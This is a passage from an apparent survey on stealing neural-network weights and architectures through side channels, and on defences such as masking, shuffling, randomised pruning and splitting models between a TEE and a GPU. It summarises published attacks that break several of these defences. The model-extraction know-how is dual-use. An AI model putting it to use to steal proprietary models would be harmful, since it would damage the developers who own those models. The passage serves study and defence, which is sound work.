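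A network's architecture includes the number, type and size of its layers. Larger layers take longer to run, and different types of layer produce different patterns of activity. Architecture therefore affects long stretches of a trace, while a single weight changes a few bits for an instant.

Kurian and colleagues recorded the radio emissions of Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator used in the company's Pixel and Coral products. They worked out the settings of each layer in turn by comparing the recording with those of candidate layers. They identified the settings with 99.91% accuracy on networks that included MobileNet V3, Inception V3 and ResNet-50. Earlier methods relied on training a recognition program in advance and failed on architectures missing from the training data. The attacker needed physical access to the device with its fan and heat sink removed, and had to be able to run other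 models on it. The attacker also supplied the inputs but did not need to see the outputs.

This attack did not recover any weights, but a press release from NC State, the researchers' university, quotes one of them as saying that the method has "effectively made a copy of the AI model". The release also says that the technique recreated a stolen model with 99.91% accuracy, but that figure describes the layer settings. A thief who had only those would still need to find suitable training data and pay for training.

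In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues later attacked the same chip and reconstructed the images that a network was processing. This threatens the privacy of the device's users but does not reveal the model. There appears to be no published side-channel attack that recovers weights from the Edge TPU.

Architecture also leaks over longer distances. Researchers from KAIST in South Korea and universities in Singapore and China presented ModelSpy, an attack on GPUs, at the NDSS security conference in 2026. Nanowerk's *Single antenna can steal AI model blueprints through walls* (2026) reports that the attack works from up to six metres away with an antenna small enough to hide in a bag. ModelSpy recovered the structure of a network's layers with up to 97.6% accuracy, according to Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna*. The attack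 doesn't require an exposed chip or contact with the machine, but it recovers the network's architecture, not its trained weights.

How much that matters depends on the product. Many companies build on a published model family such as Llama, whose architecture anyone can look up, so the attacker learns only which family the company used. If the network's design is secret, an attack like ModelSpy could reveal the architecture, which *BarraCUDA* assumes the attacker already knows.

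### Why deeper layers are harder

The attacks on GPUs reached only the first one or two layers of a network. The *BarraCUDA* team expected that deeper layers would need no more traces, because its method made no assumptions about a layer's inputs. Qaiss and colleagues tested this by simulating an attacker who can measure exactly how many bits flip at each step. Such an attacker can recover a full AES key with fewer than ten traces, but could not recover every weight of a trained eight-layer image classifier exactly, even with 150,000.

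One cause is rounding. Between 8 and 16, the values a 16-bit number can represent are about 0.0078 apart. If the running total is 8 and the next product is 0.001 or 0.003, the chip rounds the new total back to 8. Two different weights can therefore produce identical results, and more traces help only if some of them contain inputs for which the results differ. Running totals tend to grow as the GPU adds more products, so the problem is worse for later weights in a long sum.

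The other cause is that a network discards information as it works. An image classifier reduces thousands of pixels to one of a few labels, so the values passing through its deeper layers vary less from one image to the next. Correlation analysis needs that variation to tell candidate weights apart. In the extreme case, an input is always zero, so the weight that multiplies it never affects the computation. Cipher designers, by contrast, want every step to make the data look more random.

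Qaiss and colleagues then asked for less than exact recovery, counting a copy as successful if it classified images about as accurately as the original. With perfect measurements, they needed the following numbers of traces:

| Network | Layers | Weights | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

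The attack on ResNet-18 failed even with 200,000 traces and more than $5,000 of computing. ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11 but nearly twice as many layers, and Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth. Three networks are weak evidence for exponential growth, but the layers within VGG-11 followed a similar pattern. The second layer needed 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000.

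Noise makes recovery much harder. The team estimated the noise in the *BarraCUDA* measurements by finding the level at which its simulation matched results that the *BarraCUDA* researchers had shared privately. This gave a standard deviation of 850, on a scale where at most 16 bits can flip. The team then attacked an EfficientNet-B0 with trained weights at this noise level and no longer corrected the attacker's mistakes. With 12.24 million traces, it exactly recovered 34% of the weights in the first layer and less than 2% (5 of 288) in the second.

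These results are strong evidence against an attacker being able to simply repeat the *BarraCUDA* method layer by layer, but weaker evidence about attacks in general. The noise estimate comes from one older experiment, and *Kraken* has since extracted more signal from each trace. The simulations also cover only 16-bit floating-point numbers. Qaiss and colleagues say that networks using integers may be easier to attack, and the networks on the Orin Nano in both GPU studies used 8-bit integer weights. Nobody seems to have run the same test through all the layers of a trained integer network.

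### Billions of weights and small adapters

There is even less published evidence for the largest models. Adnan Siraj Rakin, who studies the security of AI systems at Binghamton University, reviewed the field in 2026 on the blog Computer Architecture Today. He found that side channels had revealed model architectures in many settings, but that none could "scalably and predictably recover model parameter information" for models with billions of weights. Complete recovery might be too ambitious even for a small vision model.

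Rakin instead expects attackers to look for coarser facts about the weights, such as their signs, how many are zero and how many bits each one uses. These could help them train a model that behaves like the original. Such training usually requires some of the original training data, which Rakin notes an attacker may not have. This is one researcher's opinion, but it agrees with the experiments. In the most ambitious experiment, fewer than 10,000 parameters were listed as recovered, about a millionth of a model with 10 billion.

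However, an attacker may not need most of those weights. Horvath and colleagues point out that many developers start from an open model and fine-tune it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's original tables of weights, the adapted table is

W′ = W + B·A

where B and A are two narrow tables. Suppose W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 4.2 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they contain only 32,768 weights between them. Anyone can download W, so the developer's secret consists of the other two tables, which are less than 1% of its size.

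None of the studies described here recovered such an adapter. The one in this example would have more than a hundred times as many weights as the layer in *Kraken*, and a model usually has adapters for many tables, some of them in deeper layers. For a weight whose neighbors are unknown, Horvath and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to test up to about 18 trillion combinations. They consider this feasible for a well-equipped attacker targeting a small set of weights, but the estimate assumes more control over the inputs than language models normally allow. A company that fine-tunes an open model still shouldn't count the original's billions of weights as protection, because the attacker already has them.

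## Masking and hiding applied to neural networks

Researchers have been adapting masking and hiding to neural networks since 2019. *Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real et al., 2026) reports that most defences proposed for networks use one or the other and require extra time, energy or hardware. The overhead depends on the operation, because masking suits some parts of a network much better than others.

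### Splitting a weight by addition

Boolean masking splits a value with XOR. A neural network mostly multiplies and adds, so arithmetic masking, which splits a value by addition, is more natural for its weights. Designers use it for Kyber's long-term secret. The shares add up to the secret modulo a fixed number, meaning that a total wraps around to 0 when it reaches that number.

Suppose a weight is 5 and the chip works modulo 256, the range of one byte. The chip draws the random number 200 as one share and stores 61 as the other, because 200 + 61 = 261 and 261 − 256 = 5. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, it multiplies each share separately:

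200 × 3 = 600, which is 88 modulo 256

61 × 3 = 183

The results add up to 271, which is 15 modulo 256, the correct answer. The chip never handled the number 5, and it can keep 88 and 183 separate as shares of the result.

A whole weighted sum works the same way. If each weight w is split into shares r and s, then

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … = (r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + …) + (s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + …)

The chip does the ordinary calculation twice, once for each share, and needs no fresh random numbers along the way.

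This works only while the inputs are public. After the first layer, the inputs depend on earlier weights, so they need protection too. Multiplying two split numbers takes four products and fresh randomness, like the masked AND described earlier. In *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks*, Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues (2022) count four multiplications for each one in an unprotected layer. Some designers save work by splitting only the inputs. An attacker who does not know the number entering a multiplication cannot predict the product, even though the weight is not split.

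### Signs, comparisons and rounding

Between layers, a network applies a nonlinear activation function. A common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0, so the chip has to determine whether a split number is negative. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, the values 128 to 255 stand for −128 to −1. The shares 200 and 61 add up to 5 modulo 256, but 200 and 50 add up to 250, which stands for −6. Neither share reveals the sign by itself. The sign is the top bit of the sum and depends on the carries from all the lower bits, so the chip has to compute those carries in masked form.

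Comparisons are just as awkward, because finding the larger of two numbers means finding the sign of their difference. Image networks make many comparisons in max-pooling, a step that keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. Most classifiers also end with a comparison to pick the most likely label.

Athanasiou and colleagues count 174 basic operations for a masked ReLU, compared with 2 for an unmasked one, and 298 for a masked max-pooling comparison, compared with 4 for an unmasked one. But a neuron with 784 inputs performs 784 multiplications and only one ReLU, so the ReLU makes up less than 3% of the neuron's masked operations. These counts exclude random number generation.

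Many designs use additive shares for the sums and XOR shares for the signs, so they have to convert between them. The new weaknesses that Wang, Brisfors and Dubrova found in masked Kyber were in a conversion of this kind.

Floating-point numbers, a common format for trained weights, are hard to mask because they round instead of wrapping around. If a chip using 16-bit floating point split the weight 0.001 into the shares 8 and −7.999, it would round −7.999 to −8. The shares would then add up to 0, and the weight would be lost. Athanasiou and colleagues therefore used fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed position for the point. After each multiplication, the chip has to remove surplus digits while keeping the values masked. In their tests, masking changed a network's accuracy by between −0.33 and +0.19 percentage points. Many edge devices already use 8-bit integers, so they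 lose little by avoiding floating point.

### Three masked accelerators

A team led from North Carolina State University built three masked networks on reprogrammable chips. All three recognize handwritten digits in 784-pixel images, and each weight is a single bit representing +1 or −1. Multiplying by such a weight only keeps or reverses a number's sign, so these networks are much easier to mask than most.

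*MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2019) split the inputs by addition and left the weights whole. This caused a problem that does not arise in ciphers, because ordinary network hardware does not wrap its totals around. When the circuit splits a pixel a into a random number r and the difference a − r, the difference is positive about 75% of the time for pixels brighter than 128, but only about 25% of the time for darker ones. The sign of a supposedly random share therefore depends on the value it should conceal. To hide this leak, *MaskedNet* built the sign calculation in WDDL, the dual-rail logic described earlier.

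With the random number generator off, an attack succeeded with 200 traces. With it on, first-order attacks on the masked parts failed with 100,000. However, the sign logic leaked detectably after 40,000 traces, and a second-order attack on the activation function needed only about 3,700. The team noted that its test board had very little noise, which masking needs to be effective.

*BoMaNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) removed the sign problem by masking every addition gate by gate with XOR shares. Registers between the gates limited glitches, but with them one 20-bit addition took 100 clock cycles. The circuit works on 101 neurons in rotation, because waiting for each result before starting the next addition would have slowed the network about a hundredfold. Storing the neurons' unfinished sums accounts for two thirds of the added logic, far more than the masked adder.

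*ModuloNET* (Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) changed the network rather than the defence, training it with sums that wrap around so that additive shares could be used without the sign leaking. The second share needs just one more ordinary adder of 5 to 10 logic cells, compared with about 716 cells for a 15-bit adder in BoMaNet's style. The activation function and final comparison still need XOR shares. Accuracy fell from 99.04% to 98.77% on digits, and from 88.60% to 87.83% for a larger network on small colour photographs.

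The table gives each design's size and delay relative to its own unprotected version:

| | MaskedNet | BoMaNet | ModuloNET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic cells | 2.7 times | 5.4 times | 3.1 times |
| Registers | 1.8 times | 6.8 times | 4.5 times |
| Time per image | 2.3 times | 1.03 times | Almost unchanged |
| Weights in the network tested | 2.9 million | 2.8 million | 59,000 |
| Traces in the first-order test | 100,000 | 2 million | 2 million |
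| First-order leaks found | In the sign logic | While loading the image | None |

MaskedNet's abstract gives its delay and area figures the other way round from its detailed results, which the table follows.

Masking every operation in BoMaNet added only slightly more overhead than masking some of them in MaskedNet. Compared with its own unprotected version, MaskedNet increases the product of area and delay about 5.2 times, and BoMaNet increases it about 6.1 times. BoMaNet reports a product about 100 times MaskedNet's and attributes the difference to masking every operation, but most of that gap existed before any masking. BoMaNet's unprotected version performs one addition at a time, while MaskedNet's performs up to 1,024 at once.

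Neither paper reports energy use, which matters for battery-powered devices. A circuit with several times as much active logic would normally draw considerably more power. Maji and colleagues presented another masked accelerator at the 2022 ISSCC chip conference. It protects both parameters and inputs with threshold implementations, a form of masking designed to withstand glitches. ModuloNET uses a method that also withstands glitches but needs two shares instead of three.

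### Why the tests use small networks

BoMaNet takes nearly 3 million clock cycles to classify one image, far longer than an AES encryption takes. Recording 2 million traces took Dubey and colleagues a week and produced 28 terabytes of data, and generating each statistical plot took another three days. They estimated that recording 100 million traces, as some evaluators have done for AES, would take about a year.

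The ModuloNET team ran its chip more slowly to get cleaner measurements. At that speed the full network would have needed 1.9 seconds per image, so the team cut each hidden layer from 1,024 neurons to 64 for the leakage test. It argued that the smaller network is representative because the hardware repeats the same steps for each neuron in turn. That argument is reasonable for this circuit but less so for accelerators that process many neurons together. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, note that leakage can differ significantly between layers, depending on the architecture and the input.

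Tests of the first layer are also hard to interpret. The usual t-test compares fixed inputs with random ones, so it detects leakage from the image itself as well as from anything secret. BoMaNet attributes the leak at the start of its traces to this effect. For ModuloNET, Dubey and colleagues built a separate version that split the whole image into shares beforehand, and the leak disappeared. Their threat model excludes attackers who train on a practice device, so this result doesn't cover attacks like the one that worked against masked Kyber.

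### Masked networks in software

Most small devices have no special masked circuit, so Athanasiou and colleagues wrote a software library that masks both weights and inputs on an ordinary processor. Generating random numbers was the main overhead. A layer with 784 inputs and 128 neurons needs about 101,500 of them for each run if every weight and operation gets its own. The team proved that nine are enough for first-order security, because neurons in the same layer can share them.

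Masking slowed fully connected networks by a factor of about 30 without sharing and only about 5.5 with it. Networks that pass small filters over an image reuse each weight many times, so they need fewer random numbers, and masking slowed the two that the team timed by factors of 2.3 and 3.3. Most of the timings come from a desktop computer, but a small network on a Cortex-M4 slowed by similar factors.

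Athanasiou and colleagues timed networks with hundreds of thousands of weights, but tested for leakage on one with only eight weights, connecting two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. They found no first-order leak in a million traces and, as expected, a clear second-order leak. The test covered each basic operation of a fully connected network, but not the movement of data through a large program, where a processor may accidentally recombine shares.

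Later work has made the nonlinear steps more efficient. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) used lookup tables to find the sign in *ARMOR*, and reported a 42% performance improvement over Athanasiou and colleagues' method for networks with one-bit weights. They also found and removed flawed masked operations that had reduced accuracy.

### Protecting an Edge TPU already on sale

A chip's owner can't add masked gates to a finished accelerator. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2026) looked for a defence that needs no change to the hardware or firmware of Google's Edge TPU. They train several versions of each layer that work with any version of the next, and the device picks one version of each layer at random for each run. Two versions of each of six layers give 64 possible networks.

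This is neither masking nor hiding in the strict sense. The chip processes different data in each run, but each version, unlike a share, is a working set of weights. The benefit comes from extra variation in the signal, much as with added noise. For two versions, the team derived

t ≈ K / √(C·D² + C₀)

where t is the leakage test's result, D the distance between the two sets of weights, K the strength of the original signal and C₀ the variation already present. C is a constant of the device. Training therefore rewards the versions for being different as well as for being accurate.

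In a two-layer digit classifier with two versions of each layer, the peak t-value fell from 312 to 101 in the second layer, still far above the usual threshold of 4.5, and only from 155 to 152 in the first. Kurian and colleagues attribute the remaining first-layer signal to the input image. With eight versions trained to be much further apart, t-values for most of the second layer fell below 4.5, and the first layer's peak was 42.

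The last experiment used 20,000 traces, and the earlier one used 100,000. For a steady leak, t grows with the square root of the number of traces, so the later t values would have been about 2.2 times as high with 100,000 traces. The defence reduced the leak substantially, but the t values are lower partly because the experiment used fewer traces.

The Edge TPU cannot skip the versions it does not need, so for some layers it calculates all of them and multiplies the unwanted results by zero. Protecting two layers of an EfficientNet, with three versions of each, raised the time per image from 19.5 to 62 milliseconds. Accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points, the file grew by 4%, and training took 2.7 times as long. Peak t-values in the two protected layers fell by 71% and 49%. The team's main results come from leakage tests rather than attempts to recover weights, so they do not show how many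 traces an attacker would need.

### Shuffling a network's operations

Shuffling can reorder only sixteen table lookups in each round of AES, but it can reorder 784 multiplications in a neuron with 784 inputs. By the same simple estimate as for AES, an attacker who looks at a single moment would need 784², or about 610,000, times more traces than without shuffling. An attacker who adds up the readings from all 784 moments would need 784 times more. Shuffling also leaves the arithmetic unchanged. Casalino and colleagues cite a 2022 design that reorders both the multiplications within a neuron and the neurons themselves.

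However, the order must stay secret, and the chip has to compute it. The Fisher–Yates algorithm, a standard way to shuffle a list, goes through the list and swaps each item with a randomly chosen one from those remaining. According to Breier (2025), earlier research showed that networks shuffled with this algorithm were still vulnerable to side-channel attacks. Breier proposes a version that masks the step that brings each random number into the required range. Like MDPL's single mask bit, the random numbers used for shuffling protect a secret only if they do not leak.

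Shuffling also assumes that the chip performs its operations one after another. Kurian and colleagues therefore consider it incompatible with GPUs and TPUs, which perform many multiplications at once. It may still be useful for steps that run in sequence. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Shuffled-ArgMax*, propose it for a network's final choice of label, to stop an attacker from using side channels to time a deliberate fault. This use protects the network's decision but not its weights.

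### MACPruning and Double Strike

In 2025 Ding and colleagues proposed MACPruning, a defence that skips computation instead of adding it. Pruning usually removes unimportant weights from a network permanently to make it smaller and faster. MACPruning keeps these weights but skips some at random in each run. It always processes the input image's pixels that matter most to accuracy and skips each of the others with a chosen probability. It applies only to the first layer.

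Skipping disrupts an attack in two ways. Later operations happen earlier than usual, so traces no longer line up. The neuron's running total is also missing some products, and an attacker must know which ones to predict it. If ten skippable operations come before the target and each runs half the time, any particular combination occurs in only about one run in 1,024. Each further skippable operation doubles that number. Ding and colleagues therefore claimed that the number of traces needed would rise exponentially.

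Casalino and colleagues published their test in January 2026. Ding and colleagues had not released their code, so Casalino's team wrote its own version from the published description and ran it on a Cortex-M4. The protected layer had five neurons with 32 inputs each. The team targeted 35 of the layer's 160 weights, 25 of which were important.

Standard correlation analysis recovered 34 of the 35 weights with the defence off, but only 3 of the 25 important ones (12%) with it on, so MACPruning did stop the attack it was designed for. The team's new analysis recovered 24 of the 25 (96%) from the same recordings, using fewer than 50,000 traces. It missed only the weight that standard analysis had also missed on the unprotected network.

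The protection worked only if nobody could tell from a trace which operations had run. On this processor, important, unimportant and skipped operations each followed a different path through the program, and the paths differed visibly in length and power use. An attacker who can tell the paths apart knows which operations the chip skipped, so the random choices no longer conceal anything. Durvaux, Renauld and colleagues had defeated random delays in cipher software in 2012 by exploiting much the same weakness.

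Casalino and colleagues argue that rewriting the code without separate paths would not fix MACPruning, because performing a multiplication and skipping one are likely to look different however the code is arranged. MACPruning also never skips the important operations, so over many runs the pattern of skips reveals which weights matter most. They support this argument with reasoning and do not report an experiment on a rewritten version.

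The new analysis also unexpectedly recovered all ten of the unimportant weights it targeted. This worked because the processor still leaked information about one operation while performing the next, and each of these weights came just before an important one. Each skippable operation between an unimportant weight and the next important one still doubles the number of traces needed for this kind of recovery. Some of the exponential protection therefore survived, but only for the weights that contribute least to the network's accuracy.

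The experiment was small, and the team supplied the attack with the correct values of all earlier weights when recovering each new one. A real attacker would have to rely on earlier guesses, and errors could accumulate. The team also left out each neuron's first weight, which is harder to identify, and did not test deeper layers. But standard analysis had the same help and still recovered only 12%, so the help does not explain the difference between the two results. Because the team kept the original proposal's threat model, the attack breaks MACPruning as published, though on a network far smaller than most products would use.

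## Splitting a model between a protected processor and an exposed accelerator

Masking a network's arithmetic requires special hardware or makes it run several times slower. Many devices already contain a TEE, and if the whole model ran inside it, the owner could not simply read the weights from memory. But most TEEs belong to the main processor, which multiplies large tables of numbers far more slowly than a GPU, and many have little memory. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) puts the memory of Arm TrustZone, the TEE in many phones, at 16 to 64 megabytes. In Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion weights, a single table of weights from one layer needs 112 megabytes. Server TEEs can have many gigabytes, but they are still slow. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) cites a slowdown of up to 50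 times for running a whole network in a TEE.

The GPU beside the TEE is fast, but the device's owner can read everything in the GPU's memory. Designers have therefore tried to split the work so that the GPU does most of the arithmetic without revealing the weights.

### Keeping only the sensitive layers inside

The simplest split keeps the parts of the model that seem most revealing in the TEE and runs the rest on the GPU. This is safe only if an attacker can learn little more from the exposed part than from the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this was true of five designs published between 2020 and 2023.

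Their attacker wants functional equivalence, meaning a copy that gives the same outputs as the original on the inputs that matter, whether or not its weights are identical. The attacker starts from a public model with the same architecture, adds whatever weights the GPU exposes, and trains the result on a small number of the protected model's answers. The table compares the accuracy of these copies with what the same attacker achieves when the whole model is in the TEE:

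| Design | Part kept in the TEE | Average accuracy of the copy, relative to full protection |
|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 3.92 times |
| Serdab | First four layers | 4.03 times |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights | 3.91 times |
| Soter | A random 20% of layers | 3.76 times |
| ShadowNet | Activation functions, with the other layers scrambled | 4.28 times |
| No protection | Nothing | 4.28 times |

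For example, one of the protected models was a ResNet-18 that sorted small photographs into 100 categories. The attacker's copy was 15% accurate when the TEE held the whole model, 70% when it held only the last layer and 82% when it held nothing. ShadowNet did no better on average than leaving the model unprotected, because the attacker could recover 95% of its scrambled weights using a public model.

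Putting more of the model in the TEE would help, but Zhang and colleagues found no reliable rule for how much is enough. For AlexNet, an older image network, keeping the last layers in the TEE matched full protection on two image datasets once the TEE did 39% of the arithmetic. On two other datasets, the TEE had to do all the arithmetic. A developer would have to attack each new model to find a safe split, and there might not be one.

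Zhang and colleagues blame the practice of training a model on private data before dividing it, because by then training has changed the weights in every layer. Their own design, TEESlice, divides the model before training. The developer leaves a public model unchanged on the GPU and trains small additional pieces that stay in the TEE, so the exposed weights contain nothing private. With TEESlice, the attacker's copies were only 1.23 times as accurate as under full protection, and the overhead was about a tenth of that of the earlier designs. But TEESlice protects only what a developer adds to a public model, so it does not suit a model trained from scratch.

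LoRA adapters, the small additions that many developers train for an open language model, fit this pattern well. However, *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that keeping every adapter in the TEE causes long delays because data has to pass back and forth so often. It shields only the adapters measured as most useful to a thief, which again requires deciding which parts are sensitive. That may be especially hard in language models. According to *SecureInfer* (2025), sensitive information is spread throughout their layers, so older rules based on a layer's depth or the size of its weights work poorly.

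### Scrambling the weights and masking the inputs

Other designers send nearly all the weights to the GPU, but scramble them first. They might shuffle the rows of a weight table and keep the correct order in the TEE. The GPU's results are then useless unless the TEE arranges the inputs to match. This approach suits language models because multiplications by weights make up about two thirds of their computation, according to *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025). The TEE can handle the activation functions and other light steps.

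Rearranging the inputs creates a new problem. An observer who saw the same numbers before and after the TEE rearranged them could work out the secret order. The TEE therefore adds a random mask to the inputs before it sends them out, and removes the mask's effect from the result. If a is the list of inputs, m the list of random numbers and W the table of weights, then

(a + m)W − mW = aW

Suppose W is a single column containing 5 and 1, and the inputs are 2 and 3. The correct result is 2 × 5 + 3 × 1 = 13. With the masks 4 and 7, the GPU receives 6 and 10 and returns 40. The TEE holds the masks' contribution, 4 × 5 + 7 × 1 = 27, and subtracts it to get 13. In practice the numbers wrap around at a large prime, so a masked input is equally likely to take any value, like a share in arithmetic masking.

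The method comes from Slalom, a system that *From Models to Services* (2026) describes as masking a layer's inputs and checking the GPU's answers. Slalom did not try to keep the weights secret, but several later systems did:

| System | Weights on the GPU | Inputs on the GPU | What it promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowNet | Rescaled and reordered | Masked | Secret weights |
| SLIP | The less sensitive part of each table | Masked | Provable secrecy without loss of accuracy |
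| Soter | Multiplied by a secret number | Unmasked | Secret weights and detection of false results |
| TransLinkGuard | Reordered | Masked where the TEE reorders them | Secret weights that work only with the TEE's key |

SLIP splits each table of weights into a small part that carries most of the information and a large remainder, and sends only the remainder to the exposed accelerator. *SLIP* (2024) calls the technique the first to be both practical and "provably secure".

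### The price of a fresh mask

The TEE can generate m with little computation, but it also needs mW, and multiplying W by m takes as much work as multiplying it by a. In Llama 3 8B, the table that Saini and colleagues studied has 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns, so either calculation takes about 59 million multiplications. If the TEE drew a new mask for every input and computed mW each time, it could instead compute aW itself without the GPU.

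Saini and colleagues measured this calculation at more than 70 milliseconds per layer, which adds over two seconds to the time the model takes to produce each token (a word or part of a word). The obvious shortcut is to prepare a few masks in advance, store them with their values of mW, and make each new mask by mixing the stored ones in random proportions. The TEE can then find the new mask's value of mW by mixing the stored values in the same proportions, which takes very little computation. With ten stored masks, the time per layer fell to 0.23 milliseconds, and the memory needed fell from about 224 megabytes to 0.7. For a prompt of 128 tokens, the first token of the reply arrived after 3.61 seconds instead of 187.

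This shortcut undermines the secrecy of the masks. A random mask hides a number perfectly only if the system never reuses it, and here every mask is a mixture of the same ten masks. An attacker who collects enough masked values can separate the masks from the data. Saini and colleagues recovered the secret ordering of one layer of Llama 3 8B in about six minutes with a simple single-threaded program. One layer of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with about fifty times as many weights, took about 101 minutes. They assumed that the TEE itself was perfectly secure, and the attack needed no measuring equipment and no public model related to the target.

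The attack time grew only in proportion to the number of stored masks, and a TEE with 128 megabytes has room for at most about 56 masks per layer. The team reports that its reconstruction of the 8B model scored 82.34% on a mathematics test, the same as the original. The copy produced 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version, because it did not need the TEE.

Saini and colleagues attacked their own simulation of a system like TransLinkGuard. They gave it stored masks because they considered fresh ones too slow for large models. The experiment shows that using stored masks is unsafe, but a version of TransLinkGuard with fresh masks would resist this attack. They also assumed an attacker who can feed chosen values to the TEE, while many designers of such systems assume one who only watches. They did not attack ShadowNet or SLIP.

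The evidence against Soter is more direct, because its published design builds every test from the same ten stored examples. Soter hides these tests, whose answers it knows, among the real inputs to detect a GPU that returns false results. In simulation, the attacker learned to recognize the tests and could answer them correctly while falsifying everything else. This defeats Soter's check for tampering, though it does not by itself reveal the weights.

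Reusing randomness can be safe when a proof covers it, as in the masked software by Athanasiou and colleagues, but no such proof covered the stored masks. The attacker is also in a stronger position here than in power analysis, because they can read the masked values from the GPU's memory without noise.

### Matching scrambled weights to a public model

Even with a fresh mask for every input, the scrambled weights remain in the GPU's memory, where the GPU's owner can study them. Wang and colleagues treat each column of a weight table as an arrow with a length and a direction. The scrambling reorders the columns and changes their lengths, but leaves their directions unchanged. Fine-tuning a public model also changes the directions only slightly, so an attacker who has the public model can match each scrambled column to its counterpart in that model.

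The team attacked five schemes, including Soter, ShadowNet and TransLinkGuard, and matched over 99% of the columns in the models whose results it lists. After a little training, the attacker's copies were on average 1.67 times as accurate as under full protection, compared with 1.70 times for an unprotected model. Earlier tests missed the weakness because they assumed a less capable attacker who used the scrambled weights unchanged. That attacker did worse than someone who ignored the scrambled weights and started from the public model. The new attack requires a public model related to the target, so it does not work against a model that was trained from scratch and never released in any version.

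Wang and colleagues also proposed a fix, ArrowCloak. It chooses one secret arrow and adds a different multiple of it to each column, which changes the columns' directions. Their attack on ArrowCloak produced copies only 1.10 times as accurate as those made under full protection. They argued that recovering the weights would be as hard as solving learning with errors, a mathematical problem that underlies much of modern cryptography.

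In August 2026, about a year after ArrowCloak appeared, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke it and rejected its security argument in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. To prove that a scheme is at least as hard to break as a known problem is to solve, a designer has to show that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve the problem. Wang and colleagues had instead rewritten their scheme so that it resembled the problem, which does not show that breaking it is hard.

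The attack exploited the reuse of one secret arrow. Every column contains some of it, so it stands out when an attacker examines the whole table at once. Liu and colleagues recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the hidden ordering in six tests, without querying the protected model. Their copy of BERT, an older language model, agreed with the original on 99.54% of test inputs, and the attack took about 12 seconds. They kept ArrowCloak's threat model, so this is a break in the sense defined earlier.

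They then tried the natural remedy of using more secret arrows. The TEE has to undo the effect of each one, so its work grows with their number:

| Secret arrows | Copy's agreement with the original | TEE arithmetic, relative to using no GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.05% | 100% |

The task was to label text as positive or negative, so 48% agreement is no better than guessing. But by that point the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU. These are counts of operations, and actual running times would depend on the hardware.

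### A shared weakness and a new repair

A month later, *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) showed that seven published schemes scramble weights with only four basic operations. They reorder columns, rescale them, alter a small fraction of the entries, or add a mask built from a few secret directions, as ArrowCloak does. One attack worked against all five schemes tested and against the four operations combined. On average, the attacker's copies were 1.45 times as accurate as copies made under full protection, compared with 1.46 times for copies of an unprotected model.

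One of the five was LoRO, which Xiong et al. (2025) had presented as giving a thief no advantage while making the model only 1.49 times slower. Some schemes regularly change how they scramble the weights, much as a secure chip can change its key. This did not stop the attack, because each new version conceals the same weights and an attacker can compare several versions. Changing a chip's key, by contrast, gives the attacker a new secret to find.

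Designers store masks and choose simple operations to limit the TEE's computation. Zhou and colleagues note that adding a completely random number to every weight would hide the weights well, but the TEE would then have to multiply each input by the whole table of random numbers to correct the result. That takes as much work as multiplying by the weights themselves. The secret therefore needs enough structure for the TEE to undo it with little computation, and attackers have repeatedly found that structure.

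Zhou and colleagues propose a repair that mixes both the rows and the columns of each table, so that no exposed column corresponds to a single original one. The repair reduced the accuracy of the attacker's copies to the level expected under full protection. However, they tested it only against their existing attack, without adapting that attack to the new scheme, and ArrowCloak had also looked nearly perfect against the attack it was designed to stop. They do not claim that the repair is secure in general.

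Even a secure split may save less time than the GPU's speed suggests. In the team's prototype, one block of BERT took 903 milliseconds with the new scheme, of which the GPU spent only about 5 computing. The rest was spent scrambling, moving data and restoring results. Optimized code would presumably run faster, but the data would still have to pass between the TEE and the GPU at every layer.

### Single-use masks and larger TEEs

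These attacks do not prove that every efficient split must fail. A system can, for example, prepare masks in advance and use each one only once. *Maverick* (2026) does this on servers, where a trusted GPU passes multiplications to an untrusted one. It generates text 10 to 12 times as fast as MOSAIC, a similar recent system whose masked weights take up about 290 gigabytes. But Maverick's times exclude mask preparation, while MOSAIC's include it. Preparing masks in advance lets the work be done when the system is less busy, but it still has to be done, and a busy phone with little secure memory may not be able to store many masks.

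Other teams are still proposing new ways to scramble weights. Wang, Guan and colleagues present one in *SLIM*, where they describe existing schemes as either secure but slow or fast but insecure.

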